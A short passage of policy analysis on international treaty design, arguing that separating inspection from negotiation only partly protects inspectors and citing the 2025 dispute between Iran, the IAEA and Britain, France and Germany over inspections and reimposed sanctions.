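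Within a coalition, countries with leverage over the supply chain could press the superpowers for a deal until they signed one, and leave the inspections to other countries. The treaty could also set the penalties in advance, so that the inspectors had no say in them.

Europe's dealings with Iran suggest that separating inspection from negotiation only partly protects inspectors. Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran and threatened it with sanctions, while the IAEA carried out the inspections. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on terms for resuming inspections. Later that month, the three governments brought back UN sanctions, and in November they backed a resolution at the agency's board demanding more information from Iran. Iran responded by cancelling its agreement with the agency.
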